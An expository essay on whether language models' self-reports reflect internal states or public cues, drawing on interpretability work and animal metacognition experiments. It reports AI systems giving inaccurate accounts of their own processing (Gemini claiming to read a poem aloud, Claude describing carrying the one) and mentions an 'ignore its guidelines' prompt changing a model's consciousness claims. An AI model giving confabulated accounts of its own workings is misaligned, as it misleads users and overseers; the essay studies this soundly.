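# Testing whether language models' self-reports draw on their internal states or on cues

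## Two explanations for an accurate self-report

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. They learn to predict the next word from large collections of text, and after further training they answer questions, including questions about themselves. Researchers call a model's statements about itself self-reports. Examples include statements that it is confident, that it does not know, that it carried the one when it added two numbers, or that it has no feelings. Some self-reports are true, but a model may produce a true one without drawing on the state it describes.

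Reports of confidence are the easiest to check. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Google's model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked it to choose a confidence class for each. Answers that Gemma rated lower were more likely to be wrong. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random, the right one had the higher rating about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

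On the state explanation, the model's low rating drew on an internal signal that its answer was unreliable. On the cue explanation, the rating was based on how hard the question looked. Anyone reading the question can tell that most people don't know who received some engineering society's award in 2010, and that most language models would get it wrong. A model that had only learned which questions look obscure would also report low confidence on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

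The explanation that accurate self-reports draw on cues should be taken seriously. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model of similar size, to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama reached 77.6% accuracy and Qwen 78.2%. If Llama had used internal information about what it knew, which Qwen couldn't access, its predictions should have been more accurate than Qwen's.

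The comparison with a stranger is older than language models. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton discusses metacognition, which means monitoring or controlling one's own cognitive processes, and compares two situations. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You try to retrieve the title, and your reply depends on whether it comes to mind, which nobody else can check for you. In the second, a friend asks whether you could answer a question that his six-year-old has about psychology. If you are an expert in psychology, you will say yes and probably be right, without searching your memory or even hearing the question. You have reasoned from your training, your record with such questions and what six-year-olds tend to ask. Hampton points out that your friend, who knows all this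 too, could guess about as accurately as you.

Hampton calls the mechanism in the Skinner case private and the one in the six-year-old's case public. A private mechanism relies on privileged access, a way for a system to learn about its own state that an outside observer lacks. This access need not be infallible, since you can feel sure of a title and be wrong.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart to the six-year-old's question. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and a model can report whether its own temperature is high or low. If the model is first asked to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting; if it is asked for a "factual" sentence, it generally reports a low one. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, judges the temperature just as accurately. The model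 therefore seems to base its report on the text, even though the report sounds like a description of its internal state.

When an outsider is as accurate about the subject as the subject's own report, researchers can't infer private access from the report's accuracy. The subject may still have looked inward. An expert, for example, might search their memory before replying to a friend and reach the same answer that the friend reached by reasoning. To support a claim of private access, a researcher has to find cases where public information isn't enough to give the right answer, or examine the subject's internal states directly.

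### What researchers can read and change inside a model

Unlike a colleague's memory, the inside of a language model is open to measurement. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. At every layer the model reads the current token's vector along with those of earlier tokens, computes something from them, and adds the result to the current vector:

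new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, or hidden states. The computation at later tokens can use the activations from earlier ones, so a model could in principle store a judgment at one point in the text and retrieve it later. The model can also reread the words it has already produced, but anyone else can read those too.

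A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some label from activations. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one for the question at issue here. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of a trivia question, before it had produced any answer, and then noted whether the answer turned out right. Averaging the activations for questions it got right gives a vector μ₁, and averaging those for questions it got wrong gives μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the space of activations, and a new question with activations h gets the score

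(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer.

Results with six open models give both explanations a little support. A probe trained on trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It did so better than an input-only baseline, a predictor that sees the wording of the questions but not the model's activations. This suggests that the activations contain information the wording lacks. But on the trivia questions themselves, the baseline did slightly better than the probe, and neither predicted success well on school maths problems. Without an input-only baseline, a probe's success is hard to interpret.

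In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two kinds of information in a model's activations on a question. Public information is what any model reading the question could compute, while private information is specific to the model, such as whether its own attempt at recall succeeded. In most comparisons, probes on a model's own activations predicted its success about as well as probes on another model's activations did. But the two models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts the other's too. On questions where only one model succeeded, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Models therefore do seem to have some private information about factual recall, but not much, and a comparison across all questions hides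 it.

A probe shows what a model's activations contain, but not whether the model uses that information when it reports on itself. To test this, researchers usually change the activations and see whether the report changes. They choose a layer and a token, add a vector to the activations there, and let the remaining layers run on the result. The text and the model's parameters stay the same. The vector usually comes from subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) subtracted a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters, which gave a vector for something like "all caps" or shouting. Adding a vector that represents a concept is called concept injection.

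Kumaran and colleagues used the technique on confidence. They contrasted trials with high and low ratings to get a confidence vector, and added it at the line break just after Gemma's answer. This raised the model's stated confidence, and adding the opposite vector lowered it. Adding the vector one token later had no effect. They also transplanted the activations at that line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell although the question and answer hadn't changed. Transplants between trials with similar confidence didn't shift the rating in a particular direction.

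This is the best support so far for the state explanation, at least for this model and this sort of report, because it shows that the rating depends on a signal the model stored earlier. It only partly rules out the cue explanation, since the stored signal might itself be a summary of how obscure the question looked, which an outsider could have worked out from the text. Xiao's result and Kumaran's do not contradict each other, because Xiao's concerns whether a self-prediction contains anything an outsider couldn't supply, while Kumaran's concerns whether a report depends on a particular internal state. A good case for privileged access needs to show both.

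Some experiments teach a model a reporting task by putting labeled examples in the prompt. The model then labels a new item, without any change to its parameters. The labels can be anything, including facts about the model's activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), researchers measured where a model's activations for each sentence fell along a direction, sorted the sentences into two bins, and gave the model sentences with their bin labels. If the model then labels new sentences correctly, it may have learned to read its activations, or it may have learned that the sentences in one bin tend to describe people behaving badly.

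Introspection can't be defined as any report that depends on activations, because everything a model outputs depends on activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative is using its internal representation of the review, yet no one considers this introspection. Labelling the review is a first-order process, which works on the task itself. A second-order process represents something about a first-order process, such as that its answer was a guess.

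On a first-order account of confidence reports, the signal that selects the answer also sets the confidence rating, so a weak signal produces a hesitant report. On a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer after it is selected. Only the second-order account allows a model to choose an answer firmly and then rate it as probably wrong, because a first-order rating rises and falls with the strength of the choice.

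The first-order/second-order distinction differs from Hampton's. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes some threshold. The rule would be accurate, and it would have privileged access because it uses information nobody could get from the prompt. But much like a smoke alarm, it would detect a condition without representing anything about its own processing. Whether that should count as introspection depends partly on how the term is defined.

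### Why fluent talk about inner states is weak evidence

We usually learn about a person's inner state by asking. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. Gemini produced six lines of verse and a six-step account, from brainstorming to revision, which claimed that it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had not read the poem aloud. Its training text was full of people describing how they write, and the account is a decent imitation of those descriptions.

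Some false self-reports are harder to spot than the one about the elephant poem. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the model used parallel paths, one to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but developed its own way of doing them.

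In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched training text for the phrase "as an AI language model". It never occurs in one large collection from before chatbots were common, and it occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a later one. In the small set of example dialogues that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens. A small assistant whose training included such dialogues denied being conscious 23 times out of 25. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious 19 times out of 25. When asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with walks by the river and jogging in the park.

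The assistant in these tests had about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one may well give steadier answers. But we wouldn't learn much from steadier answers if training had produced them. Šekrst also points out what sceptics tend to overlook, that if training makes a model's claim to be conscious unreliable as evidence, it makes a denial unreliable for the same reason.

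A model can learn true self-reports from training text as easily as false ones. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". It can do so because the description was in its training data, without inspecting its own architecture. Reports of confidence may work similarly. People hedge more when a subject is obscure, and a model trained on their writing presumably learns to do the same. It could then say "I'm not sure" in response to the right questions by imitation alone.

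Research on animals is useful here because animals can't describe their mental states, and a monkey has read nothing about uncertainty. To find out whether a monkey monitors its own memory, psychologists had to design tasks that tested for it, typically by letting the monkey skip a test for a smaller or surer reward. They also had to consider whether the animal might be responding to outside cues, as Clever Hans did, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended signals from the people around it. Hampton notes that without verbal reports, researchers can infer a private mechanism in an animal only by excluding the likely public ones. He lists four classes of mechanism that could produce the behaviour, including introspection.

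*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) applies this approach to language models because their self-reports are hard to trust. The approach fits models imperfectly. A laboratory animal has to learn its cues over many rewarded trials, so an experimenter can track what it has had the chance to learn, whereas a language model has already learned a huge number of cues before testing, and mostly nobody knows which. If anything, this makes the controls used in animal research more necessary. Those controls were developed during a debate that began in 1995 over a bottlenose dolphin that could use a paddle to avoid hard trials.

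## The case that animals monitor their own uncertainty

J. David Smith and colleagues published the dolphin experiment in 1995. As Hampton describes it, the dolphin heard a tone and had to press a left paddle if the tone was at 2100 Hz or a right paddle if it was lower (1200 to 2099 Hz). Tones near 1200 Hz were easy to classify, but the closer a low tone came to 2100 Hz, the more likely the dolphin was to mistake it for the 2100 Hz tone.

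Once the dolphin had learned the task, the researchers gave it a third paddle, which it could press to replace the current trial with an easy one, a 1200 Hz tone. The dolphin could earn rewards fastest by answering the easy trials and declining the hard ones, and it mostly did so. It seldom pressed the third paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2100 Hz. It also tended to waver near that threshold, as an unsure person might.

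Smith and his collaborators think the dolphin declined because it was uncertain. Smith, Wendy Shields and David Washburn later proposed that animals in such tasks respond to a feeling of uncertainty, which differs from the experience of an objective stimulus such as a tone. On this view, the tone only creates the difficulty, and the dolphin responds to the difficulty. A University at Buffalo press release, published on PsyPost as *Self-reflective mind — in animals! Psychologists report on continuing advances* (2012), described an emerging consensus that animals share "functional parallels" with conscious human metacognition. The release relayed Smith's own view of the field, so it is weak evidence of a consensus. But "functional parallels" is a fair name for the claim, because an animal could monitor its uncertainty and act on it whether or not the monitoring is conscious.

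Hampton sets four behavioural criteria for demonstrating metacognition. The animal must do something that can be scored for accuracy or efficiency, such as pressing the left or right paddle. Its performance must vary, because if a dolphin never made mistakes, the researcher could not compare its declines with its errors. The animal must also have a second behaviour that could reveal monitoring or control, such as pressing a third paddle to decline a trial. Finally, the researcher must measure whether the two behaviours are correlated, here by checking whether the dolphin declined the trials it was likely to get wrong.

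The dolphin met all four criteria. By Hampton's count, monkeys and rats have too, while pigeons haven't done so reliably. Hampton stresses that meeting the criteria doesn't establish the mechanism, so the case that animals monitor their own uncertainty has to rest on the details of the tasks. His fourth criterion suggests which details matter, because he says the correlation is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for example by testing it on something it never had a chance to learn. Smith's team controlled how hard each tone was, but couldn't know whether the dolphin had heard a particular one clearly.

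### Skipping a memory test

Memory tests appeal to researchers who suspect that animals look inward, because a memory, unlike a tone, can't be observed from outside. In 1998 Smith and colleagues showed rhesus monkeys four polygons made from random dots, one after another, and then a single polygon. The monkeys had to judge whether it had been among the four. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* reports that there were two monkeys, both nine years old. They could answer "there", "not there" or "don't know". If they answered "don't know", a short delay was followed by a trial that showed only the correct answer, which guaranteed them a reward.

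People and monkeys remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones. Smith's monkeys showed this pattern, and among polygons that had been on the list, they declined most often on those from the middle. The researchers had assigned 101 polygons to list positions at random, so a polygon's shape gave no hint of its position, and the monkeys couldn't have been declining middle items by avoiding certain shapes. People given similar tests also tend to answer "there" for the first and last images and "don't know" for those in between.

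One result fits less well. Both monkeys declined the test most often when the polygon hadn't been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials. But Baker did well on them, so he was declining tests he would usually have passed. He may have felt less sure than he should have. Still, if accurate declines are evidence of monitoring, inaccurate ones must be some evidence against it, and Baker's results matter more because there were only two monkeys.

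### Looking first and betting afterwards

Some experiments don't use a decline response. In a 2001 study, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter tested children, chimpanzees and orangutans using opaque tubes, one of which contained food. On some trials the subject watched the experimenter hide the food, and on others it didn't. The subject could choose one tube and keep whatever was inside, but it could bend down and look through the tubes first. Subjects looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, and tended to choose straight away when they had.

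Hampton, Zivin and Murray found the same pattern in rhesus monkeys in 2004. They let the monkeys get used to the tubes, and to looking down them, without ever rewarding them for looking selectively when they didn't know where the food was. They also kept the number of critical trials small, so the monkeys had little chance to learn the pattern during the test. The dolphin, by contrast, had many trials to learn when the third paddle was the better choice. A monkey that looks when it needs to, without having learned to do so in the experiment, seems to be acting on its own ignorance. The results for capuchin monkeys were less clear, as only some of them looked selectively, and only under some conditions. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of the field, reports no significant differences between great ape species, though gorillas sometimes respond a little differently, possibly because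 they mind the effort more or are more confident.

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an arctic fox, describes a task in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys rate their confidence after they answered. A rhesus monkey saw six pictures on a touch screen and then nine together, only one of which came from the six. It touched the one that seemed familiar. Before it learned whether it was right, it chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The rewards were on-screen tokens, which the monkey exchanged for food once it had enough.

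The best bet depends on the chance p that the answer is right. If the large reward is worth L and the small one S, the high-confidence icon pays more on average when

p × L > S

or when p is greater than S/L. A monkey that guesses among nine pictures has p = 1/9, about 11%, and should take the small reward unless the large one is more than nine times as valuable. A monkey that remembers the picture should bet high. To bet well, then, it needs some estimate of p on each trial. The monkeys in the experiment chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors, and the low-confidence icon more often after errors.

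After the monkeys learned to bet on their perceptual judgments, they also bet appropriately with new stimuli and then on memory tests. Any feature of the pictures that had marked a perceptual trial as hard would have been useless in the memory tests. The monkeys were therefore presumably relying on their confidence or, less interestingly, on something in their own behaviour, such as how long they took to answer.

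### Choosing before the test appears

In his own 2001 experiment, Hampton had rhesus monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. He first trained them on a matching task. A sample image appeared on a touch screen and vanished. After a delay, four images appeared, and the monkey had to touch the one that matched the sample. Hampton gradually lengthened the delay until the monkeys' accuracy was better than chance but not perfect, so that they would remember on some trials and forget on others. The monkeys saw new images every day.

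He then put a choice at the end of the delay. On two-thirds of trials the monkey saw two icons, according to *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis by Templer (2009) that Hampton supervised. One icon led to the test, where a right answer earned a favourite food and a wrong answer earned nothing. The other ended the trial with a guaranteed food that the monkey liked less. On the remaining third, only the test icon appeared, and the monkey had to take the test.

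The trials without a choice are central to the design, because they show how well the monkey would have done if it had never declined. Suppose it declines a fraction d of tests when it can. Its accuracy on forced tests should then be a mixture:

forced accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on chosen tests + d × accuracy on the tests it would have declined

If the monkey declined tests at random, or whenever it preferred the other food, its memory would be equally good on the tests it chose and the tests it was forced to take, so it would score the same on both. It would score higher on the chosen tests if it declined when it had forgotten. Suppose it declines 30% of tests, scores 80% on those it chooses and scores 65% when forced. It must then be getting only about 30% right on the forced tests it would have declined, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four images. This calculation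 assumes that losing the option to decline doesn't itself upset the monkey and make it perform worse.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. Smith's list experiment had found the same difference, but there the decline option appeared together with the test. In Hampton's version, the four images were still hidden when the monkey chose whether to take the test, so it couldn't look at them and decline because none stood out. It had to base its choice on something already available during the delay.

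The memory of the sample is an obvious candidate, and Hampton tested it by omitting the sample on occasional trials that the monkeys couldn't predict. The delay and the two icons followed as usual. The monkeys had nothing to remember and could only have guessed, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. This is the kind of evidence that Hampton's fourth criterion calls for, because the experimenter knew that the memory was absent. It also counts against the idea that the monkeys usually declined because of a distraction, such as a noise or an itch, since distractions should have been no more common on the trials without a sample.

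Hampton also varied the delay. The monkeys rarely declined tests after short delays, but when the delay was longer than usual, their matching got worse and they declined more often. But when they could decline, their accuracy on the tests they took stayed high even after long delays, as expected if they mostly skipped tests on which they had forgotten the sample.

Hampton distinguishes three ways the monkey could be monitoring its memory. The simplest is a signal that indicates whether a memory is present without revealing what the memory is of. Alternatively, the monkey might call up the image and judge how vivid it is. Or it might try to recall the moment when it saw the sample, and decline the test if it couldn't. All three would produce the results above, though only the last resembles what people usually mean by recollecting an event. The case for monitoring holds whichever is right,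 because even a monkey with only the signal would be using information about its own memory that an observer of the screen lacks.

Hampton concluded by elimination that introspection was the most likely explanation of these results, but only tentatively, because he had considered only some of the alternatives. A decade later, Hampton (2019) wrote somewhat more confidently that some of the metacognition in monkeys "appears to be based on introspection of private mental states". He also expects animals, like people, to have introspective access to some of their cognitive systems but not others.

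### Why many tasks might share one explanation

Each of these experiments has weak points, and the positive case relies heavily on those weak points being different. The dolphin could have learned to avoid certain tones, but the monkeys with the lists couldn't have learned to avoid certain polygons. Those monkeys could see the test when they declined it, unlike the monkeys in Hampton's experiment. Templer calls this approach triangulation and argues that consistent results across tests with different flaws make the case for memory monitoring very compelling.

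Templer ran a similar experiment with real food instead of a screen. Six rhesus monkeys watched an experimenter hide a favourite food under one of four cups. After a delay, they could choose a cup or decline the test and get a food they liked less. They were more accurate when they had the option to decline. They also used it appropriately when Templer changed the task in two ways that weakened their memory and one that strengthened it. Templer offered the decline option at the same time as the test, unlike Hampton in 2001, so the experiment supports Hampton's result but lacks his most useful control.

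Monitoring would explain all of these results in the same way. The animal registers that it doesn't know, and then skips the test, looks for the answer or bets low, depending on what the task allows. Without monitoring, each result needs its own explanation, perhaps tone frequency for the dolphin and slow responses for the monkeys that bet. Monitoring is the simpler explanation if the same process is at work in every task. But if one ordinary cue, such as hesitation, were available in most of the tasks, the agreement between the results would be much weaker evidence for monitoring.

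Smith, Michael Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, agree that simple associative learning, in which an animal learns which stimuli or actions tend to bring reward, could make animals appear to monitor their uncertainty in some tasks. But they think it explains some of the field's important results poorly. They would rather researchers build on those results and work out what cognitive and decision-making abilities underlie them.

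Pigeons' failures may also be evidence that these tasks require more than learning which stimuli lead to food. Pigeons are good at that kind of learning, so one might expect them to do well if it were enough. Yet two studies that asked them to decide before the test, as Hampton's monkeys did, found no metacognitive performance. This evidence is only suggestive, because a bird might fail a task for many reasons unrelated to monitoring. Templer concludes that the ability to monitor memory is probably widespread among apes and Old World monkeys, such as rhesus monkeys, while the evidence for capuchins is unclear. The ability could plausibly have evolved for foraging, since an animal that can tell whether it remembers where the food is can avoid useless trips.

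Perhaps the most intuitive part of the case is that monkeys resemble people. In similar memory tests, people say "don't know" about the same items that monkeys decline, and we generally believe that people who say this have noticed a gap in their memory. Because monkeys are also our relatives, it seems natural to suppose that a similar process produces their choices. But the analogy depends on how well we understand the human case, and people don't always consult their memory either, as Hampton's example of the six-year-old's question shows.

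## The case that cues explain the same behaviour

An animal that skips hard tests may be responding to its own uncertainty or to something else that goes along with hard tests. Hampton sorts the possibilities into four classes: environmental cues, behavioural cues, response competition and introspection. Only introspection requires the animal to access its own mental states. For each of the other three, he describes a control that would rule it out.

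Environmental cues are features of the test or its surroundings. An animal may earn little food when images are hard to tell apart or when its memory has faded over a long delay, and it can learn to decline whenever the images look alike or the delay has been long. A distracting noise could become a cue in the same way. Researchers exclude environmental cues by changing them. If the animal declines the right trials as soon as it meets new images or conditions, it can't have been relying on the old cues.

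Behavioural cues come from the animal itself. Monkeys often look back and forth between images before they choose, and animals generally take longer over wrong answers than right ones. Hampton thinks it safer to assume that a monkey hesitates because it has no ready answer than because it knows it is unsure. The monkey could still learn that declining the test after hesitating brings more reward, and an observer timing its responses could learn the same. Experimenters can control for this by making the animal decide whether to take the test before it sees the test, when it has nothing to hesitate over.

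Response competition can make an animal decline difficult trials even if it has learned nothing about difficulty. Suppose the animal can press left, press right or decline, but can do only one. If it has a strong tendency to press left, it does so before it declines. If it has no strong tendency either way, it is more likely to decline because no other response comes first. Similarly, a rat that knows where the food is in a maze goes straight there and so explores less. Researchers can exclude response competition by offering the decline response before or after the test instead of alongside it.

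Introspection has no such control, so the case for it is only as good as the list of alternatives that researchers have excluded.

### What each experiment leaves open

Hampton rates seven experiments, or pairs of similar ones, against the four classes. Introspection remains possible in all seven. The other three classes also remain possible for the dolphin experiment and for a 1997 experiment in which monkeys judged how densely pixels filled a box. The experiment with lists of polygons rules out environmental cues, because nothing on the screen showed a polygon's position in the list, but it does not rule out behavioural cues or response competition. The betting experiment rules out environmental cues and response competition but not behavioural cues. For the experiments with food hidden in tubes, Hampton considers environmental and behavioural cues unlikely and response competition possible.

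The list also includes a 2007 experiment by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal, in which rats judged whether a noise was short or long. The rats had to accept or decline the test before it began, which excludes response competition and makes behavioural cues unlikely. But they never had to transfer to new stimuli, so they might have learned which durations to avoid. Hampton rates his own 2001 experiment highest, considering behavioural cues unlikely and the other two cue-based classes excluded. That rating could be biased because the work is his own, though he rated his tube experiment lower.

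The remaining explanations are plausible. Kornell's team reported that their monkeys took longer to answer when they were wrong, and tended to bet less after slow answers. A monkey could therefore have based its bet on how long it had taken to answer. Hesitation accompanies errors in both perceptual and memory tests, so this habit would have carried over when the task changed. In the tube experiment, a monkey that had seen the food hidden might have been so ready to reach for that tube that it didn't look first.

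Hesitation might even explain why the monkey Baker often declined tests when a polygon hadn't been on the list, although he did well on those tests. If he was slow to answer "not there" even when he was right, a habit of declining after hesitation would have made him skip tests he could pass. Hampton suggests checking the response times. If they show that he was slow, Baker's results would support the cue explanation.

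The dolphin's behaviour is the easiest for critics to explain by cues, because the tones became harder to classify as their frequency rose. The dolphin may have pressed the third paddle, which declined the trial, because it felt unsure or because it had learned that tones just below 2100 Hz seldom led to a reward. Hampton proposes testing it on a new range, where it would have to tell 3100 Hz from tones between 2200 and 3099 Hz. If it had learned to respond to uncertainty, it should immediately decline tones just below 3100 Hz, whereas if it had learned about particular frequencies, it would have to find out by trial and error which new ones to avoid. Even if the dolphin passed, it might have been using its own wavering near the threshold as a cue. Because all three paddles were available at once, it might also have pressed the third only when its tendencies to press the other two were weak.

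### A model that declines hard tests without monitoring

The comparison between chosen and forced tests, which Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth introduced in 1999, once seemed a good safeguard against cue explanations. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), describe the standard that followed. The animal should decline more often as tests get harder, and its advantage on chosen tests over forced ones should also grow. Foote and Crystal's rats met this standard, and so did at least one of Hampton's monkeys.

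In 2008, J. David Smith and three colleagues showed that a simple model could meet it too. This was awkward for the field because Smith had started the research on dolphins and monkeys. In the model, every possible response has a strength. A primary response, such as "short" or "long", is strongest for the stimulus at its own end of the range and weakens exponentially with distance from that stimulus. Declining has the same modest strength for every stimulus because it always brings the same reward. The animal makes whichever response is strongest.

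Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. An animal hears sounds on a scale from 0 to 10 and should call those below 5 "low" and those above 5 "high". The anchors are at 0 and 10. At a distance d from its anchor, each response has

strength = exp(−0.3 × d)

and declining always has a strength of 0.3. For a sound at 1, "low" has a strength of 0.74 and wins easily. At 3 it still wins, with 0.41. At 5, "low" and "high" are both down to 0.22, so the animal declines. The curve crosses 0.3 at a distance of about 4, which means that declining wins between about 4 and 6 and nowhere else. The animal skips the hard sounds, although nothing in the model represents difficulty or doubt.

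The model also produces the difference in accuracy if hearing is imperfect. Suppose each sound seems either 1.5 higher or 1.5 lower than it is, with equal chance. A sound at 4 then seems to be at 2.5 or 5.5. If the animal has to answer, it correctly says "low" in the first case and wrongly says "high" in the second, so it is right half the time. If it can decline, it still says "low" at 2.5 but declines at 5.5, so it is right every time it answers. A sound at 2 seems to be at 0.5 or 3.5, and the animal correctly says "low" to both, so the option to decline makes no difference. The advantage on chosen tests appears only when the sounds are hard, as the standard requires.

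The animal in this example doesn't know which sounds it has misheard. It benefits because a sound that seems far from the middle is unlikely to have come from the other side. So when an animal does better on tests it chooses, we can conclude that it would have done worse on the tests it declined, but not that it identified those tests by monitoring itself.

Crystal and Foote accept that the model explains their own rats' behaviour. They also think it weakens the evidence from transfer to new tasks. Such transfer rules out a learned habit of declining particular stimuli, but an animal that has earned food by declining might bring a slight general tendency to decline into any new task. If the task is completely unfamiliar, no other response is strong, so the animal declines. If the animal has already practised the task without the option to decline, its responses will be strong for easy items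 and weak for hard ones. It will then decline the hard ones the first time it can, just as an animal with a general concept of uncertainty would.

Removing the reward for declining may not help either. In one experiment, monkeys that declined got no food and went straight to the next trial, but those that answered wrongly had to wait 20 seconds. Crystal and Foote simulated this experiment, varying the strength of the decline response, and found that one strength produced the most food per minute. Declining still increased the rate of food because it saved time. The monkeys had also earned food earlier for moving the joystick in the direction that now meant "decline".

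### Extending the model to memory

Hampton's 2001 experiment seems harder to explain this way, because his monkeys declined before they saw the test and so had no stimulus to judge. Crystal and Foote propose replacing distance from an anchor with the fading of a memory. The tendency to take the test weakens as the trace of the sample image decays, while the tendency to decline stays the same, so after long delays the tendency to decline is stronger. On trials without a sample, the most recent trace is left over from the previous trial and has had even longer to fade. The model therefore predicts that the monkey will decline, as Hampton's monkeys overwhelmingly did.

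Hampton replied to the critics in *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition* (2009). He asks whether models based on competition can work when the animal can decline before the test appears. In his own experiment, the monkey could not yet match an image when it chose whether to decline, so matching could not compete with declining. A fading trace could have weakened the monkey's tendency to touch the icon that led to the test, but Crystal and Foote's explanation has to add this as an assumption.

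A fading memory is also a strange thing to call a cue, because a monkey that uses it has a private mechanism by Hampton's definition. Crystal and Foote reply that all representations are internal, and that the monkey uses the same memory trace to pick the matching image, which nobody calls metacognition. They reserve that word for second-order processes, such as knowing that one doesn't know an answer. Here the two sides may agree about what the monkey is using and disagree about what to call it. The simplest form of introspection Hampton considers is a signal that a memory is present, and that would be very hard to tell apart from a strong trace.

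Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009, a different paper from Crystal and Foote's despite the title), derive similar results from the rewards for each response. Their model animal perceives each stimulus with some error and chooses the response with the highest average reward given what it perceived. They apply the model to Foote and Crystal's rats, which earned six food pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. A rat that gives the likelier answer has at least a one-half chance of being right, so it can expect at least three pellets on average. A rat that maximised pellets would therefore have no reason to decline.

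The model fits only if the rats dislike risk, so that six pellets are worth less than twice as much to them as three. Jozefowiez and his colleagues give n pellets a value of n^c, and the rats' behaviour fits best with c = 0.46. Declining is then the better choice when

p × 6^0.46 < 3^0.46

or when p is below about 0.73. The rat doesn't need to work out this probability or notice that it is unsure. It needs only to have learned what each response tends to pay when a noise seems about that long.

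The model fits the rats' behaviour imperfectly. It declines the easiest tests less often than the rats did, and it is more accurate on chosen tests at every duration, whereas the rats were more accurate only on the hardest. As Jozefowiez and colleagues point out, this makes the model look more metacognitive than the rats. Their first attempt to model memory tests failed because the model declined more often as the delay grew and then less often again, which Hampton's monkeys did not do. The model worked once they let it use the length of the delay as well as the memory.

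The length of the delay is public information, and there is some evidence that animals use it. Pigeons also decline more after long delays, but they are no more accurate on the tests they choose. Jozefowiez and his colleagues think the pigeons respond to elapsed time and not to the state of their memory. They report the same pattern in one of Hampton's monkeys when he varied the delay, so the result for long delays is weaker than it looks from the other monkey alone.

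### Learning the pattern from rewards

The modeller draws the curves by hand in the strength model, whereas the simulated animal in a reinforcement-learning model starts with no preferences and adjusts its responses according to the rewards that follow them. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, used a simple reinforcement-learning model to answer an experiment by Justin Couchman and colleagues that seemed to exclude associative learning. The monkeys in that experiment met the hardest trials only when feedback was delayed, so they couldn't easily link each trial with its outcome, but they still learned to avoid those trials. Couchman's team concluded that the monkeys were monitoring their decisions. Le Pelley's model reproduced the key findings without any monitoring.

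The range of results the model can reproduce matters more than its fit to any one of them. Reviewing the debate in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Crystal (2019) notes that Le Pelley's simulations also produced the main patterns in Foote and Crystal's rat data and in Hampton's 2001 data. These tasks are very different, so the critics can no longer be accused of inventing a separate explanation for each experiment, which had been one of the better arguments for monitoring. However, the simulated animal still has to learn about something different in each task, such as the length of a noise in one and the state of a memory in another, so a shared model doesn't quite amount to a shared cue.

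Smith and others have looked for flaws in the details of the critics' models. Crystal thinks this misses the models' purpose. The models show that a system without metacognition can, in principle, produce the results that researchers had taken as the hallmark of metacognition, and nobody offered the models as a complete theory of animal learning.

### Being uncertain without representing uncertainty

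In 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that ordinary beliefs and desires are enough to explain the behaviour, provided they come in degrees. He rejects both metacognition and simple associative learning as the explanation. A monkey that only weakly believes a box is densely filled has only a weak reason to answer "dense". When its reasons for two answers are nearly equal, it becomes anxious and declines to answer in order to escape an unpleasant situation. The monkey is uncertain, but its beliefs are all about the box and what will happen if it answers, so it doesn't represent itself as uncertain.

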